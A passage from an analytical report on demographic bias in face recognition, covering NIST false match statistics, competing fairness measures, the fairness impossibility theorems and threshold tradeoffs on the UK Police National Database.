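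Both companies were still among the most accurate developers in March 2026, as was the US company Paravision, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Algorithms with similar miss rates can have very different FMRs for the worst-affected group. In June 2024, Paravision compared itself with the 25 vendors that had the lowest miss rates and found that the next best vendor's worst-group FMR was more than five times its own, as Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias* reports. Paravision had reason to choose a measure that favors it, but anyone can check the comparison against NIST's table.

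Some people in the industry think that NIST's ratios overstate the problem. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of one leading company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company finds racial groups differ by a factor of about 1.5. The Federation also warns that dividing one noisy estimate by another amplifies the noise, that cameras and lighting may differ between countries, and that some photographs carry the wrong name.

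These problems seem too small to explain a factor in the hundreds. A billion pairs split among 50 groups gives each group 20 million, which would produce about 1,300 false matches at a rate of 1 in 15,000. Small groups have fewer pairs, and reusing the same people adds noise, but neither is likely to turn a factor of 1.5 into 358. Wrong names can create false matches when two photographs of one person are treated as showing different people. This can hardly produce a rate of 1 in 50, because two random records seldom belong to the same person. It could noticeably raise a rate of 1 in 15,000, but that would make the best-served group look worse and the ratio smaller. Klare's figure may instead reflect broader groups, different photographs or a better algorithm.

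### The 1 in 16 result

The 1 in 16 figure comes from searches that compared good visa-style portraits with a gallery of 349,746 adults photographed at border crossings. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that about 0.2% of searches for East European women who weren't in the gallery returned a false candidate. Grother's chart covers 38 algorithms and doesn't label the one that produced the figure, but the layout suggests that the algorithm came from Clearview AI, a US company that supplies many police forces.

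More than half of the 38 algorithms had an even higher rate for East Asian women than that one, and the worst returned a stranger in about 40% of searches. But one algorithm had a rate of only about 1 in 1,600, lower than its rate for East European women. Its low rate helps rule out duplicate entries in the gallery as an explanation for the high rates. If many East Asian women were in the gallery under two names, correct matches would count as false alerts, but an accurate algorithm should then have found those duplicates too and had a high rate itself.

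The rates depend partly on who is in the gallery. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* extends the formula for a search to several groups. If FMR(i, j) is the rate at which someone from group i falsely matches someone from group j, and n(j) is the number of people from group j in the gallery, then while these rates are small

FPIR(i) ≈ Σ FMR(i, j) × n(j), summed over all groups j.

Most false matches occur within a group, so the largest term is usually the group's own FMR multiplied by its own numbers. Dividing a group's false alert rate by its numbers in the gallery therefore gives a rough FMR, which NIST calls the implied FMR. For the algorithm with the 1 in 16 result, this gives:

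| Group | People in the gallery | Searches returning a stranger from the same group | Implied FMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian women | 94,115 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| East Asian men | 61,147 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 6 million |
| South Asian women | 63,412 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 2 million |
| South Asian men | 64,094 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 6 million |
| West African women | 10,675 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 0.2 million |
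| West African men | 12,163 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| East European women | 27,994 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 14 million |
| East European men | 17,188 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 22 million |

East Asian women had about 31 times as many false alerts as East European women. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, and the remaining factor of about 9 is due to the algorithm. The algorithm was worse at telling West African women apart, with an implied false match rate about seven times that for East Asian women, but the gallery held few West African women for them to be confused with.

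A different gallery would change the order. If the gallery were the same size but held equal numbers from all eight groups, about 1 in 5 searches for West African women would return a stranger, compared with only 1 in 34 for East Asian women. If it held only East Asian women, about 1 in 5 searches for East Asian women would return a stranger, and very few searches for anyone else would. A gallery drawn largely from one group therefore exposes that group to nearly all the false alerts, and the gap is largest when the algorithm also has a high FMR for that group.

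The number of false alerts also depends on who passes the camera. If the system searches the gallery for p(i) people from group i who aren't in it, the expected number of false alerts in that group is p(i) × FPIR(i). A shop in a neighbourhood where most people belong to one group may draw both its watchlist and its customers mostly from that group.

Experts generally believe that two strangers' fingerprints or irises are equally likely to match whatever groups the strangers come from. If so, everyone in the gallery adds equally to everyone else's risk of a false match. Faces are different, but even there the groups aren't fully separate, since NIST found that some algorithms often confuse boys and girls aged 12 to 20 with one another.

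These calculations don't apply to search algorithms that skip or adjust the individual comparisons.

NIST's slides recommend setting a ceiling on false alerts for the group that has the highest rate of them. With the gallery in the table, that group is East Asian women, and cutting their rate from 1 in 16 to 1 in 500 would require a threshold strict enough to remove about 97% of their false alerts. With a gallery balanced between the groups, the group with the highest rate would be West African women.

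### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

A buyer comparing hundreds of algorithms needs to reduce 50 group rates to a single number. NIST published a report on ways to do so in 2022. When the draft came out, Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* said that gaps had narrowed but that it was hard to tell by how much. NIST's table now includes several measures, among them:

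- The ratio of the worst group's FMR to the best group's.
- The worst group's FMR divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean of n rates is the nth root of their product.
- The Gini coefficient, which compares every pair of groups.

For n groups with rates r(1) to r(n) and an average rate m, the version of the Gini coefficient that runs from 0 to 1 is

G = Σ |r(i) − r(j)| / [2n(n − 1)m]

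where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of groups. The international standard on demographic differences requires the second and third measures, according to NIST.

The three can disagree completely. Take three invented algorithms, each tested on five groups:

| Algorithm | FMR per million in the five groups | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1,000 | 3.98 | 0.25 |
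| Y | 50, 50, 50, 50, 250 | 5 | 3.62 | 0.44 |
| Z | 10, 10, 200, 200, 200 | 20 | 3.31 | 0.46 |

Y is the fairest by the ratio, Z by the geometric mean and X by the Gini coefficient. The ratio depends only on the two extreme groups, so X scores badly because it is exceptionally good at telling members of one group apart. The geometric mean reduces that effect but doesn't remove it. The Gini coefficient uses the differences between groups' rates, so it is almost the same whether the best group's rate is 0.1 or 1 per million.

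The measures also differ when a small group has no false matches. The ratio then has a denominator of zero, and so does the comparison with the geometric mean, because a single zero makes that mean zero. The Gini coefficient can still be calculated. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022), by John Howard and colleagues, proposes a score that adds the Gini coefficients for false matches and misses, using weights that the user chooses. This avoids the flaw in De Freitas Pereira and Marcel's score, which is based on raw differences.

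All three measures leave out the worst-affected group's own FMR, which someone in that group would care about more. It is 100 per million with X, 200 with Z and 250 with Y. For an operator that plans to use one threshold, this is probably the most useful figure to compare, as long as the thresholds were set in the same way for every algorithm. An operator planning separate thresholds would do better to compare each group's misses when FMR is equal across groups.

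### Large ratios and small rates

The industry responded to NIST's 2019 study by arguing that one group's false match rate can be many times another's and still be low. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that, outside Somalia, nearly all the comparisons between countries gave false match rates below 1%. In the mugshots, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any racial group or either sex.

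In one-to-one checks, a large ratio between groups can matter little when error rates are low. A phone owner in a group with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 is at little risk of a stranger unlocking the phone, so it matters little that another group's rate is 1 in 100,000. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the ratio would stop mattering if errors became rare enough, say one or two in a billion.

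That point is much weaker for searches. One of the Association's examples is an algorithm with an FMR of 0.025% for black men, or 1 in 4,000. If a casino used it at that threshold with a watchlist of 500 black men, about 12% of black male visitors who weren't on the list would set off an alert. A sensible casino would use a stricter threshold, but then it would need to know the FMR for black men at that threshold.

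Better algorithms miss fewer genuine pairs at strict thresholds. On pairs of mugshots, the best algorithm of March 2026 missed 1 genuine pair in 500 at an overall FMR of 1 in a million, the Federation reports. That FMR is 30 times lower than the one NIST uses for its table of false matches. If the worst group's rate fell in proportion, a rate of 1 in 50 would become 1 in 1,500, but it might well fall by less, because gaps tend to widen at strict thresholds. An operator with good photographs can therefore set a limit on the worst group's FMR that would once have caused many more misses. It still has to find the threshold that meets this limit, which it can't work out from overall accuracy figures.

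A strict threshold causes more misses when the photographs are worse. The algorithm that did best on mugshots missed about 1 in 30 people when it searched visa photographs for matches to pictures taken at a kiosk.

### What the tests leave out

NIST tests the algorithms that developers choose to submit, and not every company takes part. Anyone can also ask a general-purpose language model that accepts images whether two photographs show the same person, and *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* examines how such models treat different groups. A small gap between groups would mean little unless the model were also accurate, because a model that guessed at random would wrongly match half of all strangers in every group and still score perfectly on all three measures of disparity.

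The groups are also only a rough guide to the people an operator will meet. NIST leaves out birthplaces with a lot of recent immigration, such as the UK, France and the United States, so its figures for people born in Nigeria may not hold for black Londoners. The mugshots are labelled by race, but they come from the United States.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on poor images. No large collection of surveillance footage records both who is in each picture and which group they belong to, so nobody can produce a table like NIST's for such footage. Grother's slides show that poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. In one example, a face only 32 by 24 pixels got a high score against a stranger. In another test, false matches at a fixed threshold became more common as people turned their heads away from the camera. An operator that sets its threshold using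 good portraits could therefore get more false alerts than it expects in every group. The Federation says there is some evidence that gaps between groups widen as the task gets harder.

Records from working systems rarely separate the algorithm's errors from problems with other causes. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Rite Aid had also used poor photographs and trained its staff badly. If the watchlists in those stores contained more black and Asian people, customers there would have had more false alerts even from an algorithm with the same FMR for every group.

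## What the fairness impossibility results rule out

The chance that a face recognition alert is correct depends on the system's error rates and on the share of people passing the camera who are on the watchlist. When that share differs between groups, no operator can make an imperfect system equal across groups in every way that people might call fair. Researchers proved several versions of this in 2016 and 2017.

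The impossibility results arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that US judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, recounts how the news organisation ProPublica checked the scores against later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9% of black defendants had scores that ProPublica counted as high-risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. The developer replied, also correctly, that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races.

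### Equal error rates and unequal alerts

Let p be the share of people searched who are truly on the list. Let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates (for a gallery search, the TPIR and FPIR). The share of alerts that are right, known as the positive predictive value or PPV, is

PPV = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different values of p, their PPVs must differ. The only exceptions are systems that never give a false alert or never give a correct one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote the same relationship as

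FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

where FNR is the miss rate. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a high-risk label were equally reliable for both groups and the miss rates were equal, the black defendants' FPR would have to be about 1.6 times the white defendants'. ProPublica's figures give a ratio of 1.9, partly because black defendants also had a lower miss rate.

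Chouldechova also calculated that, at the error rates ProPublica reported, if a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would serve an average of 78 days more than white defendants.

Now take a watchlist system with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% in both groups. In one group, 1 in 1,000 people who pass the camera is on the list. In the other, 1 in 5,000 is. For every 100,000 people searched in each group, the system produces:

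| | Heavily listed group | Lightly listed group |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| False alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 15% |

An innocent person has the same risk of a false alert in either group, but an officer who stops someone from the lightly listed group after an alert will be wrong 85% of the time. The operator could make alerts equally reliable for both groups by raising that group's threshold. If the scores follow normal curves, the group's FPR would have to fall to about 0.018%, and its miss rate would rise from 10% to 21%. Innocent people in the heavily listed group would then be almost six times as likely to trigger a false alert as innocent people in the other group.

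An operator faces the same conflict when it chooses between equal false match rates per comparison and equal false alert rates per search. Suppose a watchlist holds five times as many people from one group as from another. Suppose also that the two groups pass the camera in equal numbers, listed people in both are equally likely to turn up, and false matches happen only within a group. If the false match rate is the same for every comparison, innocent people in the heavily listed group get five times as many false alerts. But five times as many listed people from that group also pass the camera, so alerts are equally reliable in both groups. Equalising false alert rates per search makes alerts more reliable in one group than in the other.

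Better algorithms reduce the problem. If the FPR were 1 in a million and the TPR still 90%, alerts would be right 99.9% of the time in one group and 99.4% in the other. The share of wrong alerts would still be five times as high in the second group, but few people would be affected.

### When the scores are probabilities

Chouldechova's result applies after someone has set a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, looked at the scores themselves, when these are probabilities. For a watchlist, their three conditions are:

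- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who are not on the list get the same average score in both groups.
- People who are on the list get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a system can meet all three only if p is the same in both groups or the system predicts perfectly. The proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, the average score across a whole group must equal p. Call the average x for people who are not on the list and y for people who are. Then

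(1 − p)x + p·y = p

and therefore

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Suppose a system's scores are calibrated, meaning that in each group, a score equals the fraction of people with that score who are on the watchlist. If the groups have different shares of people on the list, the average score of listed people and the average score of unlisted people can both be equal across groups only if every listed person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the shares are the same, a system can meet all these conditions without perfect scores, but it may still be useless. For example, an operator could meet them by giving everybody a score equal to that share.

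In the watchlist case, suppose that listed people have an average score of 0.6 in both groups. Unlisted people then have an average score of about 0.0004 in the heavily listed group and 0.00008 in the lightly listed one.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates (the values of p) or nearly perfect prediction. But they measure how close base rates are by the difference between them, and 0.1% and 0.02% differ by only 0.08 percentage points. The approximate theorem may therefore rule out little for a watchlist, even though people would notice that one rate is five times the other.

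Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that an operator that insists on calibration can also equalise the average score of innocent people, the average score of listed people, or one weighted combination of the two errors, but no more than one of these unless prediction is perfect.

Equalising even one of these averages can make the scores much less accurate. Suppose that listed people average 0.9 in both groups, so that innocent people average 0.0001 in the heavily listed group and 0.00002 in the other. To equalise the averages for innocent people without a better algorithm, the operator has to make the scores worse for the lightly listed group. Pleiss and colleagues' method is to replace the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate, here 0.0002. The operator would have to do that to 44% of the group, which would lower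 the average score of its listed members from 0.9 to 0.5.

The method fails if listed people's scores average only 0.6. Innocent people in the heavily listed group then average 0.0004, but even ignoring everyone's results in the lightly listed group would raise its innocent members' average to only 0.0002. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to equalise false positive rates for COMPAS. They object to their own method even where it works, because it helps nobody and harms people chosen at random, but they proved that no other calibrated solution has fewer errors.

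These limits apply to the scores, and decisions based on them are slightly less constrained. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a calibrated score can lead a rational decision-maker who ignores group membership to decisions with equal error rates across groups. These decisions generally differ from the most accurate ones, and Chouldechova's formula implies that alerts would still be less reliable in one group.

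### When the algorithm separates one group less well

Base rates are seldom the main obstacle in one-to-one checks, because nearly everyone who tries to unlock a phone or pass through a border gate is who they claim to be. If 1 traveller in 10,000 is an impostor and the gate's FMR is 1 in 1,000, only about 1 match in 10 million is false. In a group with a fifth of that impostor rate, about 1 match in 50 million would be false, a difference too small for an officer to notice.

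The impossibility theorems are also a weak reason for Salvador and colleagues to set aside equal miss rates. Half the pairs in Racial Faces in the Wild, one of their two test sets, are genuine by design, so the ethnic groups have about the same base rate, which is one of the exceptions to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. The obstacle on that test set is that the algorithm separates genuine from impostor pairs better in some groups than in others.

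Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out when separate thresholds can equalise both error rates, a condition they call equalised odds. Changing a group's threshold moves the group along its own ROC curve, which plots true positive rate against false positive rate, so two groups can have the same pair of error rates only where their curves meet. If the groups' scores differ only by a constant shift, the curves coincide. If the algorithm separates one group less well, the curves may meet only at the useless extremes of accepting everybody or nobody.

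The operator can then equalise both errors only by making some decisions at random. In the earlier two-group example with poorer separation in group B, separate thresholds gave both groups the same FMR but left misses of 1.1% in group A and 3.8% in group B. To raise A's misses to 3.8%, the operator could lower A's threshold very slightly and reject 2.7% of A's comparisons at random, which would not help group B. In general, at each false positive rate, equalised odds limits every group to, at best, the performance of the group served worst at that rate.

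Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the algorithm's weakness hurts the operator, who then has a reason to improve it for the worst-served group. But it also hurts the people whom the system rejects at random. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) object in *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* that random thresholds waste the information in an accurate score, and that people in one group may have no access to the odds available to people in another.

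How much the operator would have to rely on chance depends on the gap in separation between the groups. Researchers often measure separation with d-prime, the distance between the average genuine and impostor scores in units of their standard deviation. For one algorithm in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, d-prime was 6.69 for African Americans and 6.59 for white people, so separate thresholds might come close to equalising both error rates. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports a much larger gap in mugshots of African Americans, with a d-prime of 8.7 for women and 10.3 for men. Using only photographs with neutral expressions narrowed that gap by just 5%.

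A single measure of separation can miss differences between groups at strict thresholds. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) compared four algorithms' accuracy on East Asian and Caucasian faces. For most of the algorithms, accuracy across all thresholds differed little by race, but all four were more accurate on Caucasian faces at low false match rates. An operator should therefore compare the groups' curves near the threshold it plans to use.

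A watchlist has both problems. Poorer separation between matches and non-matches in one group prevents the operator from equalising both false alert and miss rates across groups without randomising some decisions. Even if the operator did equalise them, alerts would still be less reliable in the group with the lower base rate.

### One standard of risk

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) looks for the rule that prevents the most violent crime for a given number of detentions. Detaining somebody is worthwhile if their probability of committing a violent crime exceeds the cost of detention, measured in crimes prevented. The best rule is therefore a single cut-off on that probability for everyone. If a policymaker also requires equal false positive rates across races, the best rule generally has a different cut-off for each race.

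"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" used data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County to compare rules that each detained 30% of defendants. A single risk cut-off for all defendants detained 32% of the black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14% of the white defendants who did not. Equalising those rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. It also meant that 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single cut-off would have released.

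This is an argument for one threshold on calibrated risk, not on similarity scores. In the two-group example, a genuine pair is about 75 times as likely as two strangers to score exactly 3.72 in group A, but only 13 times as likely in group B. If genuine pairs are equally common in both groups, holding B to A's risk standard requires a threshold of 4.03, which is between the global threshold and the 4.22 that equalises the FMRs. B would then have about twice A's FMR and a miss rate of 2.5%.

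Under a single standard of risk for a watchlist, officers would stop an innocent person from a heavily listed group on a weaker resemblance, because a larger share of that group is on the list. Suppose that officers act only when the probability of a true match is at least 50%. In the heavily listed group, where 1 person in 1,000 is on the list, they need a score about 1,000 times as likely to come from a genuine pair as from strangers. In the lightly listed group, they need one about 5,000 times as likely. If the first group is heavily listed because police have watched it more closely, the rule adds to the effect of that closer policing.

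Hardt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the most accurate score combines individual evidence with group membership, and say this seems to be "profiling". They also show that no test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish this case from one in which the score relies on a relevant fact about each person, such as income in a loan decision.

The best cut-off also depends on whose interests the operator considers. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a bank's most profitable lending threshold may not be the best one for society. Similarly, a police force that gives little weight to the harm of a wrongful stop will choose too low a cut-off for everybody.

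### Whether approximate equality is enough

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that operators rarely need exact equality. They counted the combinations of PPV, FPR and miss rate that two groups could have, in whole percentage points, across a wide range of base rates. They found 3,640 combinations when the groups had to match exactly on all three measures, and 199,314 when the groups could differ by up to ten points on each. With a five-point tolerance, many combinations remained when the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart.

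They then searched five real datasets for selections of people that would approximately meet all three conditions. They often found them, but for one school exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students, no selection of any size worked. Because the search used the true outcomes, it shows whether a fair selection exists, but not whether a classifier could find it from the information available beforehand.

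This reply is stronger for exams and loans than for watchlists. The number of workable combinations was largest when base rates were near 50%, and a watchlist's base rates are a fraction of 1%. A tolerance of five points is also far too loose for false alerts, since rates of 0.1% and 5% would count as equal. Even with that tolerance, the PPVs of 47% and 15% in the watchlist case would fail the test. At an FPR of 1 in a million, the two PPVs would be close enough to pass, so approximate fairness on a watchlist depends mostly on making the system more accurate.

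In one-to-one checks, the size of the gap in error rates that people will tolerate matters more than the impossibility theorem. Miss rates of 1.1% and 3.8% are within five percentage points of each other, and the operator of a border gate might reasonably accept that. A traveller from the second group could object that the gate wrongly turns away people like them more than three times as often.

### Which equalities fairness requires

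The theorems create a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all the conditions. Long argues that it does not require equal false positive rates. In one of Long's examples, the organisers of a caving trip have to exclude people over six feet tall but know only the length of each person's stride. A woman and a man with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Because more men are tall, a single cut-off wrongly excludes 50% of the men who are short enough to go and 20% of the women who are. To equalise those rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while including men who are just as likely to be too tall. Long thinks a fair procedure gives proper weight to each person's interests when setting the cut-off, and then applies the same limit on risk to everyone.

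Long's argument doesn't justify the gaps that NIST found, because it assumes a calibrated score. The false match rates differ because the same similarity score is weaker evidence of a match for some groups than for others, so a global threshold on such scores is unfair by Long's own standard. Once the scores are calibrated, the argument is a reason not to equalise false alerts on a watchlist across groups with different base rates.

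By contrast, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that innocent people in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". This argument seems stronger for a watchlist than for a caving trip, because a false alert can lead to a police stop, and the person stopped has no connection with the listed people who raised the group's base rate.

Calibration also has critics. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant. Among both black and white defendants, 20% reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The official gives black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores individual information about white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same cut-off, yet the official detains only black defendants.

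*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that a lack of calibration between groups is unfair in some settings but not others, so an example from one setting proves little about another. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects the common view that calibration gives a score the same meaning for every group. One difficulty is that each person belongs to many groups, and a score calibrated for one may not be calibrated for another.

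The theorems rule out certain equalities between groups, but an operator can still promise every group a maximum false alert rate and a minimum reliability. If the watchlist system's FPR fell to 1 in 10,000 with the TPR still at 90%, alerts would be right 90% of the time in the heavily listed group and 64% of the time in the other. The operator could then guarantee both groups that at least 60% of alerts are right, although anyone who wants equal reliability would still object.

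## What each option would have cost on the UK Police National Database

An operator that limits every group's false alerts loses some correct matches. Published test results allow an estimate of that loss for the UK Police National Database, where forces search about 19 million custody photographs for faces from CCTV, phones, dashcams and social media. In 2024 police chiefs raised the database's threshold because of bias, then lowered it a month later.

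### The test of the police algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec algorithm that the police use on the database. The laboratory used the same volunteers and ran the same number of searches as in its test of Idemia's algorithm. The gallery held roughly 30,000 custody photographs for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

Without a threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the searches for people in the gallery. In two of those three, the right person came second, and in the other the software could not process the photograph. At a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm returned a stranger in 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the gallery. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated these false matches but reduced the true positive identification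 rate (TPIR) from 99.0% to 91.9%.

| Group | FPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.9 | TPIR at 0.8 | TPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
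| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% |

At thresholds of 0.8 and 0.85, Black women had more false positives than White women but fewer misses, which is what an upward shift in a group's scores produces. But the algorithm is also worse at telling Black women apart than White women. At the threshold that gave White women an FPIR of 0.1%, the system found 98.6% of them. To get the same FPIR for Black women, the police would need a threshold of about 0.9, where the system found only 90.1% of them.

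Black men had few false positives even at 0.8, but at 0.9 the system missed 17% of them, compared with 1% of Asian men.

### The price of a limit on false positives

Suppose the police had wanted to keep every group's FPIR below 0.5%. Of the thresholds in the table, only 0.9 does this for Black women, so a worst-group ceiling would apply 0.9 to everyone. With separate thresholds, the police would use 0.9 for Black women, 0.85 for Asian women and Asian men, and 0.8 for the other three groups. The system would then find 90.1% of Black women and at least 98.6% of every other group.

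| Option | Highest FPIR in any group | Lowest TPIR in any group | Average TPIR of the six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for everyone | 9.9% (Black women) | 98.6% (White women) | 99.1% |
| 0.85 for everyone | 1.2% (Black women) | 95.3% (Black men) | 97.6% |
| 0.9 for everyone | 0.0% | 83.0% (Black men) | 91.9% |
| Separate thresholds, FPIR below 0.5% | 0.4% (Asian men and Black men) | 90.1% (Black women) | 97.5% |
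| Separate thresholds, FPIR of at most 1.2% | 1.2% (Black women) | 98.0% (Black women) | 98.8% |

The ceiling misses many more suspects than the other options because it applies Black women's threshold to five groups that don't need it. The gap would be larger if the mix of people the police search for resembled the mix they arrest. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, White men account for 69% of arrests in these six groups and Black women for 1%. With that mix, a global threshold of 0.8 would miss about 12 of every 1,000 suspects in the gallery, separate thresholds about 13 and the ceiling about 93. Separate thresholds would thus miss only slightly more suspects than the global threshold, but nearly all the additional suspects missed would be Black women.

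The FPIR limit matters as much as the method. With a global threshold of 0.85, the system finds about as many people on average as it does with separate thresholds and a 0.5% limit, and the misses are spread more evenly across groups, but Black women's FPIR is 1.2%. If the police accepted a 1.2% limit, they could use 0.85 for Black and Asian women and Asian men, and 0.8 for everyone else, and the system would find at least 98% of the people in every group.

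The published thresholds are also too widely spaced to estimate accurately how many correct matches the system would miss for Black women. Their FPIR fell about eightfold between thresholds of 0.8 and 0.85. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach 0.5% at about 0.87. Interpolating between the published figures gives a TPIR of about 95% at that threshold, so nearly half of the misses in the calculation may come from using 0.9, the next published threshold, rather than 0.87.

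Normalising the scores by group would have involved the same tradeoff, because it is equivalent to setting separate thresholds. The published error rates are not enough to work out how a correction without group labels would have performed, since that requires the individual scores and templates. A better algorithm would have led to the fewest errors, as the Idemia test showed, but the police would have had to wait for it.

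### How far the figures apply to real searches

The 9.9% figure comes from 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. The 0.1% figure for White women is much less certain because its standard error is as large as the rate itself, as happens when one person accounts for all the errors. The widely reported hundredfold gap between Black and White women therefore seems to depend on photographs of a single White volunteer. There is little doubt that a gap exists, because the difference found between White people and the other two groups would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests if their true rates were equal.

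As in the Idemia test, there were too few volunteers for zero errors to confirm that a threshold of 0.9 keeps Black women's FPIR below 0.5%. The steep fall in their FPIR between 0.8 and 0.85 is better evidence that it is low at 0.9.

The FPIR also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.8, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. A threshold that suits Black women on average may therefore be too low for young Black women and higher than necessary for older ones. Dividing the 60 volunteers into four age bands would leave about 15 in each, too few to set a threshold.

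The good image quality limits these results too, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that a force may have to adjust its threshold to suit its images. With blurred CCTV stills, the loss from moving to 0.9 could be much greater than seven percentage points.

The real gallery is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, and it is unlikely to hold equal numbers of photographs from each group. If its photographs followed the arrest figures, it would contain about 190,000 of Black women, about six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many. If false matches also occurred only within a group, and the search compared the probe with every photograph, then at a threshold of 0.8 a search for a Black woman who is not in the gallery would return someone else about half the time. For a White woman, it would do so about 8% of the time.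 The rate for Black women would be about six times the rate for White women, instead of a hundred times as in the test, but both rates would be far higher than in the test.

That calculation is rough, particularly because the White women's rate is so uncertain. But it suggests that none of the thresholds chosen above, except perhaps 0.9, would meet the 0.5% limit on the real database. White men had no false positives at 0.8 with 30,000 photographs of White men in the gallery, but the real database has millions, so they might need a higher threshold too. Separate thresholds would then prevent fewer misses than the test suggests.

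### Who a false match harms

The laboratory broke down its error rates by the group of the person in the probe image, but a false match in a search using crime footage harms the person whose gallery image was matched.

Most of the strangers the algorithm returned came from the same group as the person in the probe. The police could therefore set the threshold for each stored photograph by the ethnicity in its custody record, and expect results roughly similar to those calculated from the probe's group.

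A higher threshold makes the system miss more suspects, which mainly harms victims and the public. Black women therefore have much less reason to complain about a TPIR of 90.1% than they would if the system unlocked their phones. But the Home Office says the police also use the database to identify missing and dead people, and the extra misses in those searches harm those people and their families. The police could use a lower threshold for these searches, since a false match is less likely to make anyone a suspect.

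As with Idemia's algorithm, a threshold reduced everyone's risk of coming first in a search for someone not in the database, but made that risk less equal. With equal numbers of searches for each group and no threshold, Black women came first in 20% of searches and White men in 13%. At a threshold of 0.7, only 34% of searches returned anybody. The top candidate was a Black woman in 37% of those and a White man in 4%, so Black women came first in about 13% of all searches and White men in about 1.4%. The ratio of Black women to White men rose from 1.5 to 9.

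Removing the threshold would cause Black women in the gallery to be ranked first in searches more often, even though an auditor who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the threshold had made the system less fair. The ratio is a reason to keep raising the threshold until the risk is low for the worst-affected group.

The mix of people the police search for also had a large effect on whose photographs came first. When the laboratory weighted searches at the 0.7 threshold to match arrests, 29% of the top candidates were White men and 9% were Black women. The test gallery held equal numbers of both, so a White man's photograph was on average about three times as likely to come first as a Black woman's, even though the algorithm is biased against Black women. Black men came first nearly three times as often when searches were weighted by arrests as when they were weighted by population.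 The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect equality more than the algorithm does. Separate thresholds that give every group the same FPIR would not remove that inequality.

### The threshold rise and its reversal

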